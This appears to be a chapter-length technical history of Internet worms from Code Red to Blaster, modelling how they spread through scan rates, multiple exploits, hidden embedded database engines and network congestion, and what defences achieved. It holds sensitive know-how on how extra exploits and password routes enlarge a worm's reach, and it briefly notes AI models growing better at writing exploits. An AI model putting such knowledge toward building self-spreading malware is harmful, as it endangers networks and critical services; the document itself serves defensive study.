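The worm was programmed to spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month. Some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept the worm active through late July, so it could start spreading widely again on 1 August. CERT/CC (2001), a security response centre, warned that it would probably compromise nearly all vulnerable systems by 2 August.

By the time the worm returned, some owners had patched their machines, but its code had not changed. The return was therefore a natural experiment on the effect of N, the number of vulnerable hosts. If r was the same as in July, any change in K had to come from a change in N.

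That evening, Staniford (2001) reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that K had fallen to about 0.7. He had estimated the rate before growth showed any sign of slowing, and used it to predict roughly when the worm would run out of hosts. K had been 1.8 in July, so the vulnerable population was now a little under 40 percent of its July size, or about 140,000 hosts.

CAIDA's figures suggest a larger population. By midnight on 1 August it had counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 77 percent of the July total. Its daily checks of a random sample of the hosts infected in July showed that only 32 percent had the patch when the worm returned. If the other 68 percent had still been reachable, K should have been about 1.2.

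The two sets of figures can be partly reconciled because CAIDA's survey could classify only machines that answered, and many did not. The worm could no longer infect a machine whose owner had switched off the web server or whose provider had started blocking web requests to its customers, but the survey did not count such a machine as patched.

The number of vulnerable machines online also changed during the day. In *Code Red growth stats*, a discussion among network operators, Bellovin found steady exponential growth that was tailing off by early afternoon in the eastern United States. Another operator expected growth to rise again as people got home from work and switched on their PCs. A 24-hour count includes all of these machines, but K depends on how many are online while the worm is growing.

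The peak infection rate fits this explanation. With K at 0.7, a population of 275,000 should have produced about 48,000 new infections in the busiest hour, and a population of 140,000 about 24,500. CAIDA recorded just under 30,000. So 40 percent is a reasonable estimate of the hosts available to the worm that morning, but too low for the share of July's victims that still had the flaw.

The worm's return prompted more patching than the warnings had. In the last week of July, the patched share had risen by only about 1.5 percent a day despite heavy news coverage. After 1 August, it rose from 32 to 64 percent. By the middle of the month, it was 60 percent in the United States but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China.

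### What the simple model leaves out

Like the Kephart and White equation, the logistic model leaves out chance, which early in an outbreak mainly shifts the whole infection curve earlier or later. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times, it had infected an average of 55 percent of vulnerable hosts within four hours, but about 80 percent in the fastest runs. In 100 similar simulations by Zou and colleagues, the worm took between 200 and 258 minutes to reach 2 percent of the population.

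The model also assumes random mixing, which suits Code Red but not Code Red II, an unrelated worm that began exploiting the same flaw on 4 August. Code Red II picked only one target in eight from the whole Internet and the rest from blocks of addresses near its own. Neighbouring machines often run the same software, so nearby targets may be more likely to be vulnerable, and a copy that gets past a company's firewall can spread quickly inside. Staniford and colleagues did not try to fit a curve to Code Red II's spread, partly because they would have needed to know how vulnerable hosts cluster.

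The logistic model failed most visibly for Code Red itself on the evening of 19 July, when connection attempts began to fall at about 20:00 UTC, four hours before the worm's programmed stop. In the model, the number of infected hosts can only rise or level off, and connection attempts should do the same. CAIDA's records show that more than 150,000 of the infected hosts had stopped making attempts before midnight.

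### The two-factor model

Zou, Gong and Towsley explain the fall with two changes to the equation. People were disconnecting, cleaning and patching machines during the outbreak, including machines that the worm had not yet reached. The worm's own traffic also overloaded some routers, which slowed its search. (Congestion slowed Slammer far more in 2003.)

Their model divides the N hosts into four groups. S hosts are susceptible, I are infected and spreading the worm, R have been infected but no longer spread it, and Q became immune before the worm reached them. The infection rate β is the rate at which one infected host infects one particular susceptible host, so K is βN at the start.

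- Infected hosts drop out at a constant rate: dR/dt = γI.
- Owners protect clean hosts faster as news of the worm spreads: dQ/dt = μS(I + R), where μ (mu) measures how readily they react.
- Congestion reduces the infection rate: β = β₀(1 − I/N)^η, where β₀ is the rate at the start and η (eta) sets how strongly traffic slows the worm.
- The number of susceptible hosts falls through infection and protection: dS/dt = −βSI − dQ/dt.

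The number of hosts spreading the worm then changes at the rate

dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

The number of infected hosts, I, starts to fall once βS is less than γ. This can happen while many hosts are still vulnerable, because protection reduces S and congestion reduces β. In the simple model γ is zero, so I never falls.

For their main calculation, Zou, Gong and Towsley set η to 3. When 30 percent of hosts are spreading the worm, β falls to 0.7³, about a third of its starting value. They set the initial K to 0.8 and γ to 0.05 in the model's time units, which gives an R0 of 16. This is far above the epidemic threshold, so removing infected hosts at this rate could limit the outbreak but not prevent it.

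In simulations of the two-factor model, the total number of infected hosts began to grow more slowly once the worm had reached about half of the population, compared with about 80 percent in the simple model. According to the two-factor model, the worm had found only about 60 percent of vulnerable servers when infections levelled off at around 19:00 UTC. Staniford and colleagues had concluded from the levelling-off that it had found nearly all of them.

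If so, N was larger than CAIDA's count of infected hosts, and K = 1.8 implies a scan rate below 6 per second. With 500,000 vulnerable hosts, the rate would be 4.3 per second, slightly below the 4.7 per second that the 21-second timeout allows when no scanned address responds.

The two-factor curve follows the rise and fall of the observed attacks well, but Zou, Gong and Towsley chose its parameters to match those data. A model with this many adjustable parameters should fit better than one with two, and we cannot tell from the fit how much of the slowdown came from patching and how much from congestion. Routers did have problems, but nobody measured η directly.

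The end of the working day may also have contributed to the fall, which began at 4 p.m. on the US East Coast. The United States had 44 percent of the infected hosts. In August, CAIDA saw infected hosts disappear every afternoon and evening as people shut down their computers. An outside monitor can't distinguish a PC that has been switched off from one that has been patched, and the two-factor model treats both as immune. But Code Red lived only in memory, so switching off a PC erased the worm without fixing the flaw, and the PC was vulnerable again when it was switched back on.

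## Nimda and worms with several ways in, 2001 to 2010

Code Red exploited a single flaw, so a single patch kept it out. Nimda, which began to spread on 18 September 2001, had five ways into a computer, so closing four of them still left the computer exposed. Conficker, which infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 on, had three ways in. Both worms weaken the case for protecting a network with varied software, because a worm that fails against one program may get in through another, or through something all the computers share.

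### Nimda's five routes

CERT/CC's *CA-2001-26* (2001), the security advisory on Nimda, lists these routes:

- email from one PC to another, with the worm attached
- open network shares, which are folders that a computer lets others on its network use
- web pages on infected servers, which passed the worm to visitors' browsers
- a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that let outsiders run programs outside the website's own folders
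- back doors that Code Red II and another worm, sadmind/IIS, had left on web servers

Most of these methods had been used before. GAO told Congress in its November 2001 testimony, *Computer Security*, that Nimda used major features of Code Red II and of Melissa, an email virus from 1999. But the combination let Nimda attack office PCs as well as servers. Code Red could infect only Windows 2000 machines running IIS, whereas CERT/CC lists Windows 95, 98, ME, NT and 2000 as vulnerable to Nimda. A PC infected by email scanned for web servers, and the worm altered pages on infected servers to infect more PCs.

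Nimda also got past firewalls by email, which they have to let through. Staniford and colleagues point out that many firewalls relied on mail servers to remove infected messages. These servers recognised only malware that somebody had already analysed, so they were little use in the first minutes to hours of the outbreak. One opened message was enough to let the worm into a company, where it could spread through shares and internal web servers. If each of a company's 500 employees has a 1 percent chance of opening the message, the probability that nobody opens it is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 percent.

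At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, probes from hosts that the laboratory had confirmed as infected with Nimda rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. The total rate of probing was about three times higher. These measurements don't give a value of K for the whole Internet, because they come from one site and web probes show only part of the activity of a worm that was also spreading by email and network shares.

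In an epidemic model, the infection rates of simultaneous routes add up. Suppose each infected host infects 0.3 new hosts an hour by email, 0.3 through network shares and 0.3 by scanning, and staff clean half of the infected hosts every hour. With only one route, R0 would be 0.6 and the worm would die out. With all three, R0 is 1.8, provided that every infected host can use all of them. Closing one route reduces R0 to 1.2, still above the epidemic threshold of 1.

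### Conficker, with one flaw and then two more routes

On 23 October 2008, four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft patched the flaw that the worm would exploit. The flaw was in the Windows service that shares files and printers, and Conficker A, the first version, relied only on it. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) uses evidence from a large block of unused addresses. In the month before the outbreak, at most 3,222 addresses an hour probed the block for the file-sharing service. On 21 November the hourly number rose along an S-shaped curve to 114,911.

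A bug in Conficker, which limited its random scans to a quarter of all Internet addresses, helps to show how it spread. Before the outbreak, about 25 percent of the addresses sending the same kind of probe were in that quarter, as expected by chance. In the first hours of the outbreak, the share jumped to over 70 percent, so most of the new victims had probably caught the worm from random scans. The share then declined slowly, partly because Conficker also searched local networks and addresses near those of earlier victims.

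Conficker B followed on 29 December. It exploited the same flaw but also copied itself to USB drives and tried more than 240 common passwords on network shares. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, estimated that fewer than 1 million hosts had an active copy of A and fewer than 3 million had B. They thought the added routes might explain much of the difference, but the two versions also differed in other ways that could have affected their spread. Conficker A depended on a file of location data from an outside website, and according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), it spread less well after the file moved. B carried its own copy of the file and also shut down anti-virus programs.

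Estimates of the worm's size vary widely. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12*, give a peak of 7 million computers, while an analyst at the security company F-Secure put it at 15 million. Counting addresses is of limited help, as with Code Red. Infected computers contacted a changing list of websites for instructions, and defenders took over those sites and logged the visits. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found 223 million different addresses in the logs for 2009.

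Two independent lists can give a rough check on the total. On 25 January 2009, Aben had 1.27 million addresses that had scanned the unused block and 1.51 million from the website logs, with about 581,000 on both lists. If each list was a random sample of the same infected population, the total was 1.27 × 1.51 / 0.581, or about 3.3 million addresses. This is close to the estimate by Porras and colleagues, but some addresses on either list may not have had Conficker, which would make the result too high. It is safer to say several million than to give a single figure.

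### How many hosts can several exploits reach?

Suppose a worm carries m exploits, and each works on a share q of hosts. The worm fails against a host only if every exploit fails. If the flaws occur independently of one another, the probability of this is (1 − q)^m, so the share of hosts that the worm can enter is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 0.3 and m = 3, this is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. One worm can therefore infect about two-thirds of a network's hosts even if no single flaw affects more than 30 percent of them.

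| Exploits carried | Each works on 10% of hosts | Each works on 30% of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |

Diversity still makes the attacker's task harder. To reach 90 percent of hosts, a worm needs seven exploits if each works on 30 percent of them, but 22 if each works on 10 percent.

Extra exploits also increase a worm's reach more than its speed. Nimda could send email and scan at the same time, but a scanner that tries three exploits on each address covers fewer addresses. At the start of an outbreak with q = 0.3, three attempts on one address infect 0.66 hosts on average, while one attempt on each of three addresses infects 0.9.

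The formula gives an upper limit, because a worm may be unable to reach some vulnerable hosts. The Rendon Group cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009. Hundreds of millions had received it, so at least 85 million had not. Even the estimate of 15 million infections is far below that. Many of the other unpatched computers were presumably behind firewalls or had file sharing switched off.

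### What happens when the flaws overlap

The 66 percent figure assumes that the three flaws occur independently, which is a strong assumption. If the same 30 percent of hosts have all three flaws, the second and third exploits add no new hosts and the worm still reaches 30 percent. If no host has more than one flaw, it reaches 90 percent.

Badly maintained hosts often have several flaws at once, so a worm's different exploits work on many of the same machines. Suppose a quarter of hosts are badly maintained and have each of three flaws with probability 0.9, while the rest have each flaw with probability 0.1. Each exploit then works on 30 percent of all hosts. But any one exploit already works on most of the badly maintained hosts, so all three together reach only 45 percent of the population.

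Competing programs have the opposite effect. If three web servers each have 30 percent of the market and each host runs only one of them, exploits for all three together can compromise 90 percent of hosts. The same applies to deliberate diversity, where every host gets one of several variants. Each new exploit adds its variant's full share of hosts, so the formula for independent flaws understates the attacker's gains.

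Little good data exists on how many hosts caught more than one worm. Berkeley Lab recorded attacks from 139,000 hosts with Code Red, 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda. It saw two of these worms on 20,000 hosts and all three on 1,000. These counts probably miss most shared victims, because the laboratory could recognise one only if it attacked twice from the same address. Code Red and Code Red II exploited the same flaw in the same software, so their victims should have been largely the same machines.

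Better evidence for overlap comes from GameoverZeus, a network of infected PCs that police and researchers disrupted in 2014. According to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, up to 10 percent of its machines also had Conficker. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million computers still infected with Conficker after six years, which is less than one in a thousand of the more than a billion systems that used Microsoft products. A GameoverZeus machine was thus up to a hundred times as likely as the average computer to have Conficker. The 66 percent figure is probably too high for old flaws that remain open through neglect.

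### Layers that different hosts share

Some of Nimda's victims ran different mail programs but shared a flaw in Internet Explorer. Any mail program that used an older version of Internet Explorer to display messages could run the worm's attachment as soon as the user opened or previewed the email. Using several mail programs therefore did not protect a company if they all relied on Internet Explorer.

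Passwords had a similar effect with Conficker. Windows 7 never had the flaw that the worm exploited, but an administrator could still choose "admin123" as a password. Batchelder and colleagues analysed three weeks of Conficker attacks detected by Microsoft's security software in 2011:

| Windows version | Passwords or a user's own access | Software flaw | USB drives and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
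| Server 2003 | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| XP | 54% | 43% | 2% |
| Vista | 84% | none seen | 16% |
| 7 | 89% | none | 11% |

The data come from computers with Microsoft's security software. Their owners were probably better than average at installing patches, so the table may understate the importance of the flaw. The table also includes unsuccessful attempts, such as those on Windows 7 through USB drives, which would have failed anyway.

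Silicon Republic's *92pc of Conficker infections down to stolen passwords* (2012) reports Microsoft's (2012) figure for organisations. On home XP machines, passwords accounted for 46 percent of attempts and the flaw for 51 percent. The difference makes sense because office computers share many more folders.

Strong passwords would not have closed this route completely, because Conficker also used the access rights of whoever was logged in, much as NotPetya later used stolen credentials. A cleaned file server could catch the worm again as soon as an infected PC with permission to write to it connected. This matches the Kephart and White model, in which a cure brings no immunity.

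Diversity in one layer can achieve little when hosts share a weakness in another. Suppose 1,000 hosts are divided equally among ten variants of an operating system, and a worm's exploit works on one variant. The worm can enter 100 hosts. If 40 percent of the hosts running each variant also accept a password on the worm's list, it can enter 460. Increasing the number of variants to 100 reduces the total only to 406, whereas fixing the passwords on the original ten variants reduces it to 100.

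### The cost of another exploit

The main objection to the formula is that a worm author has to find or buy each exploit, test it and fit it into the program, so an attacker who can obtain only one or two will not reach the table's higher values. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) supports this, concluding that the main obstacle to building a highly destructive worm is developing an exploit that works on widely used software, needs no action by a user and gives extensive control of the machine. The experts and forecasters surveyed broadly agreed that this is much harder than the other tasks, though there were only about 20 of them.

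Worms up to 2010 carried few exploits. The Morris worm used two programming flaws, and Conficker used one. Nimda used a handful of flaws in IIS and Internet Explorer, which CERT/CC had already warned about. The main exception was Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It used four previously unknown Windows flaws, but governments almost certainly created it.

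The objection about size is weaker. *Inside the Slammer Worm* puts Nimda at about 60 kilobytes and Code Red at 4. Sending 60 kilobytes took only about ten seconds even over a dial-up modem. When Nimda attacked a web server, it sent the full program only after finding a way in.

New exploits are expensive to develop, which is a good reason to doubt that a worm would carry many of them, but a worm can have many routes without them. Using a list of common passwords, copying a file to a USB drive or entering through another worm's back door takes little effort. Even exploits can be cheap for anyone who doesn't have to develop them. Porras and colleagues mention a report that Chinese hackers were selling an exploit for Conficker's flaw for $37.80 before Microsoft had released the patch. Developing new exploits may also be getting cheaper, since Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became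 dramatically better at it in 2026. Worms that generate attacks as they spread would not have to carry a fixed set.

A worm cannot infect a host it cannot run on, however it gets in. Nimda's five routes and Conficker's three all led to Windows machines, and a guessed password on a Unix server would not have made a Windows program run there. Unlike the Morris worm, Nimda and Conficker carried no version for a second kind of computer. Each could infect a variety of Windows machines, but any machines on the same network that ran other operating systems would have stayed uninfected.

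## SQL Slammer and the database engine its users did not know they had, 2003

Slammer infected computers only through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within about ten minutes. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. Many owners who had not installed the patch did not know they had the database software, because it came bundled with another company's product.

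### One packet and no reply

Before using a SQL Server database, a program can send the server a query about its connection options. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) explains that this query normally contains a single byte. The worm sent 376 bytes instead, enough to overflow the buffer and hold the entire worm. With addressing information, the packet was 404 bytes. A vulnerable server that received it immediately started sending the same packet to random addresses.

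A copy of Slammer could send packets as fast as the computer and its Internet link allowed. The SQL Server query used UDP, a protocol that lets a computer send data without setting up a connection, so Slammer did not have to wait for replies as Code Red did. Moore and colleagues call Code Red latency-limited and Slammer bandwidth-limited.

The speed of a host's link determined its scan rate. Saltzer (2003), in *Slammer*, calculated a week after the outbreak that a line carrying 1 megabit a second could send about 300 of the worm's 404-byte (3,232-bit) packets a second, and a 10-megabit line about 3,000. The fastest host that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 packets a second, which takes about 84 megabits a second. They put the average during early growth at roughly 4,000 packets, or 13 megabits, a second. Some victims had very fast connections. Gerhards (2003), in *SQL Slammer Lessons*,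 reports that data centres housing customers' servers were among the worst-hit sites, and that their operators usually lacked the administrative access needed to patch those servers.

### Was it 8.5 seconds or six?

According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. In the logistic model, this means

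K = ln(2) / 8.5 = 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute

The relation K = rN/2^32, which links Code Red's speed to its scan rate, should hold for Slammer too, since both worms picked addresses at random. With N at 75,000, it gives

r = 0.082 × 2^32 / 75,000 ≈ 4,700 scans a second

This is fairly close to the observed 4,000. Slammer scanned nearly 800 times as fast as Code Red but had about a fifth as many hosts to find, so its K was about 160 times as high.

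The value of N is a minimum. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes, but they monitored only about one Internet address in 16,000, and errors in the worm's random number generator limited each copy to some addresses. As a result, many copies never sent anything to the monitors, although together the copies covered nearly the whole Internet because they started from different seeds. Government Executive's *Government largely spared in latest cyberattack* (2003) reported higher estimates, from 100,000 to 250,000.

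The doubling time is less certain than it looks. The technical report by Moore and colleagues also gives the initial infection rate as 7 new hosts per minute for each infected host, and treats this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. In the logistic model, however, K = 7 per minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds. Perhaps 7 is the number of doublings per minute, since 60/8.5 is about 7. But 8.5 seconds is also very close to 1/K for K = 7, so the researchers may have mistaken 1/K for the doubling time, as they may have done with the 37-minute figure for Code Red.

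That explanation also fits a chart in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, where the logistic curve that best matches the data has K = 6.7 per minute. If K was about 7, Slammer doubled roughly every six seconds. At 4,000 scans a second, that K would imply about 125,000 vulnerable hosts, while a K of 4.9 would imply about 88,000. Both totals are compatible with a minimum of 75,000, so the scan rate can't be used to determine which K is correct.

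### When the links filled up

In the logistic model, every newly infected host adds as much scanning as the one before. This assumption soon failed for Slammer, because once one infected server had filled a company's Internet link, a second infected server on the same link could only take capacity from the first.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* charts the probe rate recorded by DShield, a network of monitors, and shows where it departed from the fitted curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling of 2,050 probes per two-second sample at about 05:30:09. The recorded rate follows the curve closely, then abruptly levels off at no more than about 1,100 before 05:30:20. The whole rise took less than a minute at these monitors. Johannes Ullrich, who ran DShield, says in CBS News' *Internet Worm's Potential Is Scary* that "within one minute, the game was over".

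The timing differed from site to site, but across the Internet Slammer's scan rate peaked at 55 million scans a second after about three minutes. If 75,000 infected hosts had all kept up the early average of 4,000 scans a second each, the rate would have reached 300 million.

Saltzer estimated nearly the same peak from his home computer, which was receiving one worm packet every 80 seconds. If every address received packets at that rate, the worldwide total was 2^32/80, or about 54 million a second.

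The ceiling changes the equation. If S is the total number of scans per second from all infected hosts, the worm hits any particular clean host at the rate S/2^32. While S grows in proportion to the infected share a, the result is the logistic equation. Once S stops growing, it becomes

da/dt = (S / 2^32)(1 − a)

With the total scan rate S held at 55 million per second, each address is hit every 78 seconds on average, however many hosts are infected. New infections no longer speed up the outbreak, but the share of vulnerable hosts still uninfected falls by a factor of ten every three minutes. Congestion therefore limited Slammer's acceleration but protected few of the remaining hosts.

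The claim that Slammer infected 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes rests on an estimate of how much of the Internet the worm had scanned, not on a list of those machines. Moore and colleagues allowed a little over ten minutes for the worm to scan 90 percent of the Internet at its peak rate. The formula for random scanning gives three minutes, but it assumes that packets reach every network equally well, and some networks had failed under the load.

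### Why 20,000 hosts became enough

Before Slammer, rare software had some protection against random scanners because nearly every scan missed. If 20,000 hosts on the Internet are vulnerable, a random scan finds one about once in 215,000 tries. A single host infected with Code Red, scanning six addresses a second, would have needed about ten hours to find one.

At 4,700 scans a second, the same search takes 46 seconds. The table compares the two scan rates under the logistic model, with each outbreak starting on one host and no congestion.

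| Vulnerable hosts | Scans per second per host | Doubling time | Time to infect half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359,000 (Code Red) | 6 | 23 minutes | 7 hours |
| 20,000 | 6 | 7 hours | 4 days |
| 75,000 (Slammer) | 4,700 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 20,000 | 4,700 | 32 seconds | 7.6 minutes |

An organisation can do a lot of patching in four days, but in under eight minutes it may not find out about the worm at all. Moore and colleagues conclude that less popular software had become worth attacking. Their estimate for 20,000 hosts, "under an hour", is conservative compared with the model.

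A flaw present on more computers would have been worse. Saltzer considered a flaw on five million computers, each sending a thousand packets a second, and found that most would be infected in less than 30 seconds. He thought the traffic would almost certainly have paralysed the Internet, making it hard for owners to download a patch.

### A database engine inside other products

SQL Server 2000 also came in a free, smaller version for software developers, the Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine, or MSDE 2000. A company that sold backup or help-desk software could build MSDE into its product so the customer did not have to set up a database. MSDE had the same flaw as the full product.

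Microsoft (2003) named both SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 as targets in its public statement on the attack. CERT/CC published *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) on the day of the outbreak and added MSDE 2000 two days later, according to the advisory's revision history. The advisory notes that not every application with MSDE accepted queries from the network, so only some were open to the worm.

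Administrators had to piece together which products contained MSDE. Three days after the outbreak, Wysopal (2003), in *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products*, listed twelve products from companies including Dell, HP and McAfee for which he had seen no security bulletin. Several were security products. A longer list in GRC's *SQL Sapphire / SQL-Hell Slammer Worm News* (2003) includes a patch management system and the computer game Age of Mythology. Berinato (2003), in *Patch and Pray*, puts the total at about 130 applications from companies other than Microsoft. Panko mentions a warning from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that some medical equipment contained the flawed code.

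CERT/CC kept a file on how 36 vendors responded to the flaw. It had notified Microsoft in May 2002 but the other 35 only after the worm struck, many of them as late as March 2003. Eleven vendors, including Microsoft, had affected products and two did not. The file lists the remaining 23 as unknown. About a day after the flaw became public in July 2002, BindView, one of the affected vendors, sent its customers a tool for finding vulnerable systems.

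Microsoft's own products differed in whether they installed MSDE by default. Application Center 2000 did, according to Microsoft's *Application Center 2000 and the Slammer Worm*. An analyst's note from Directions on Microsoft (2003) lists Office among the programs that often installed it, but Microsoft's *Office XP Users with MSDE 2000 Installed May Be Vulnerable* explains that Office XP users got MSDE only if they ran a separate installer. Owners were therefore most likely to be unaware of MSDE if they had received it through a default installation or from another company.

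Staff at the US National Institutes of Health had to search their own disks to find out whether they had the database engine that Slammer attacked. *W32/SQLSlammer* (2003), a page of instructions for them, gives the name of a file to look for. Anyone who found it then had to check its version number to work out which patches to install and in what order.

Even a careful organisation could miss MSDE. Panko reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its database servers in July 2002, but that infected PCs with MSDE still clogged its network. The hospital processed orders on paper for about six hours.

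Owners who did find MSDE could not always patch it easily. Gerhards complains that some versions first needed a service pack (a large bundle of updates) that Microsoft supplied only on CD. A newer service pack had come out about a week before the worm, but Berinato reports that it stopped the accounting program MAS 500 from working.

All this makes host homogeneity hard to measure. A company might use backup software from Veritas, web filtering from Websense and management tools from Dell, and an inventory would show three products from three suppliers. Slammer could infect machines running any of them. Internet Explorer had created a similar shared weakness for Nimda to exploit, but users at least knew that they had a web browser. (Shared firmware later hid the same kind of likeness among cameras and other devices.)

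Hidden copies also limit what patching can achieve. Suppose 40,000 of the 75,000 vulnerable hosts were servers whose owners knew about the database, and 35,000 had an embedded copy that nobody had noticed. If every owner in the first group had installed the patch, N would have been 35,000 and K about 2.3 per minute. The worm would have doubled every 18 seconds and infected half of the unpatched hosts in less than five minutes.

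Microsoft later brought out a release of MSDE without the modules that developers had used to embed it in applications.

### How many victims had the embedded version?

The figures of 40,000 and 35,000 are invented, because nobody seems to have published a measured split. In *SQL slammer analysed*, Willison (2003) reports that security researcher Robert Graham attributed most infections to embedded MSDE, which owners were less likely to have patched or put behind a firewall. Willison gives no percentage, and the monitors could not have measured one because full SQL Server and embedded copies sent the same packet.

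Graham's conclusion is plausible because many owners did not know they had the database engine. Panko reports that Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on his corporate network were vulnerable. Berinato writes that Cooper found MSDE "in half of TruSecure's clients", which could mean its customers or its PCs, but both accounts describe only one company's experience.

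The time of the outbreak casts some doubt on whether embedded copies made up the majority. The worm struck at half past midnight on a Saturday on the US East Coast, when most office PCs were presumably off, and 43 percent of the infected addresses were in the United States. If they did, many of the embedded copies must have been on servers or on PCs that people left running. The count of 75,000 covers only the first half hour, so it leaves out any desktop PC infected on Monday.

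### Damage to computers that were never infected

Slammer had no payload. Moore and colleagues attribute most of the disruption to infected machines that flooded their own networks, either filling the first link they shared with others or crashing equipment along the way. Panko reports that two infected servers were enough to use up a firewall's memory at one company.

Dispatchers at an emergency call centre outside Seattle, which served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, worked with pencil and paper for hours. Continental Airlines had delays, and most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections.

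Bank of America's cash machines also failed, but the number is unclear. Government Executive reports that the worm shut down more than 13,000, while Panko gives 13,000 as the size of the whole network and says most of it became unavailable. Moore and colleagues mention only "portions" of it.

Slammer's scans could overload a network that had no vulnerable hosts. MIT owned a block of 16 million addresses, one in every 256 on the Internet, so it received one in every 256 random scans. Saltzer calculated that this would be about 640 megabits a second. MIT measured a peak of around 500 megabits a second, and its 155-megabit link to the public Internet was full. Replacing SQL Server with another database would have prevented infections on MIT's own machines but would not have stopped this traffic.

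The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a firewall that blocked the port Slammer used. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the worm spread from an infected server at a consultant's company through a data line that joined the plant owner's corporate network behind the firewall. The corporate network was linked to the plant's. The engineers responsible for the plant's computers had not heard of the patch.

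The plant's computers began to slow down in the morning. At 4:50 p.m., about 16 hours after the worm's release, the display that summarises the plant's safety readings failed and stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The main process computer failed soon afterwards and was unavailable for more than six hours. The worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor, which was shut down at the time, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003).

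### Filters an hour later

Microsoft became aware of the attack at 9:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday (05:30 UTC on Saturday), almost as soon as it began. Within an hour, many sites began blocking all traffic to the port the worm attacked. These filters greatly reduced the flood of packets, but by then the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable host that was switched on.

With K at 4.9 per minute, defenders could have kept the reproduction number, R0, below 1 only by cutting off the average infected host within about 12 seconds. If they took an hour, R0 would be nearly 300. Moore and colleagues conclude that only automatic defences could limit a worm this fast.

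Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because its packets all looked alike and few organisations needed outside traffic on the port it used. If it had attacked web servers through the port that browsers use, blocking that port would have cut off ordinary visitors, and Moore and colleagues think this could have done more harm than the worm. They also point out that its heavy traffic revealed its presence. A version that stopped scanning after ten minutes might have gone unidentified for hours or days and could have stayed on many machines for later use.

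A filter installed before the release could keep the worm out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the firewall would have protected Davis-Besse if the consultant's line had not bypassed it. In the model, advance filtering reduces N, while a filter installed an hour after the release can only limit traffic from hosts already infected.

People had time to protect computers that were off over the weekend. Like Code Red, Slammer existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed the worm but not the flaw. Administrators patched many servers before Monday. Desktop PCs with MSDE were much harder to find, and according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at 1 Billion* (2003), the problem resurfaced when people returned to work and switched on their PCs.

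## Blaster, Witty and the decline of Internet worms, 2003 to 2008

In August 2003, seven months after Slammer, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows itself, so it could infect home and office PCs whatever other programs their owners had installed. In March 2004, the Witty worm attacked only one security company's products, but it infected most of its roughly 12,000 victims within 45 minutes. Fast-spreading worms then became rare, partly because Microsoft changed the default settings of Windows, which most people used.

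### Twenty-six days from patch to worm

Blaster exploited a buffer overflow in Remote Procedure Call, a Windows service that lets a program on one computer request work from another. CERT/CC (2003) lists Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003 as affected. Microsoft published a patch on 16 July 2003 but held back technical details to slow attackers. According to Errata Security (2013), researchers at one firm worked out those details within an hour and had a working exploit about three hours later. An exploit became public on 26 July. Blaster's author copied code from it, and the worm appeared on 11 August.

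No single version of Blaster's exploit worked on both Windows XP and Windows 2000, so each copy of the worm attacked only one of them, choosing XP 80 percent of the time. If half of the vulnerable hosts ran each system, half of the attempts that reached a vulnerable host would have failed, so even this slight variety reduced K.

In the first few hours the number of infected hosts doubled about every nine minutes, which implies a K of 4.6 per hour, two and a half times Code Red's. The number of active hosts began to fall within eight hours and then halved every 12 hours for about four days.

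The flawed component was also in machines that few people thought of as PCs. ACM Queue describes a company whose shop payment systems began to fail, more than 100 of them in a few hours. Its staff had been looking for the fault for four hours when a security colleague told them about a new worm that involved DCOM, the part of Remote Procedure Call that Blaster attacked.

### 100,000 victims or 16 million?

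A monitor covering 1/256 of all Internet addresses recorded about 106,000 infected addresses on Blaster's busiest day. DShield, the network of monitors that had tracked Slammer, recorded up to 208,000. HITBSecNews' *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004) reports that Microsoft had found the worm on more than 16 million systems that had connected to its update service since January, and that about 8 million of them had used its removal tool.

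Part of the gap comes from timing, since the monitors' figures cover one day and Microsoft's cover about three months. The monitors also missed many victims because each copy of Blaster picked a starting address and then tried the following addresses in order. At ten addresses a second, a copy would need 19 days to cross a block as large as the monitored one and nearly 14 years to cover the whole Internet. A host that started far from the monitored block might never reach it, whereas a host infected with Code Red, which tried addresses at random, usually reached it within a minute.

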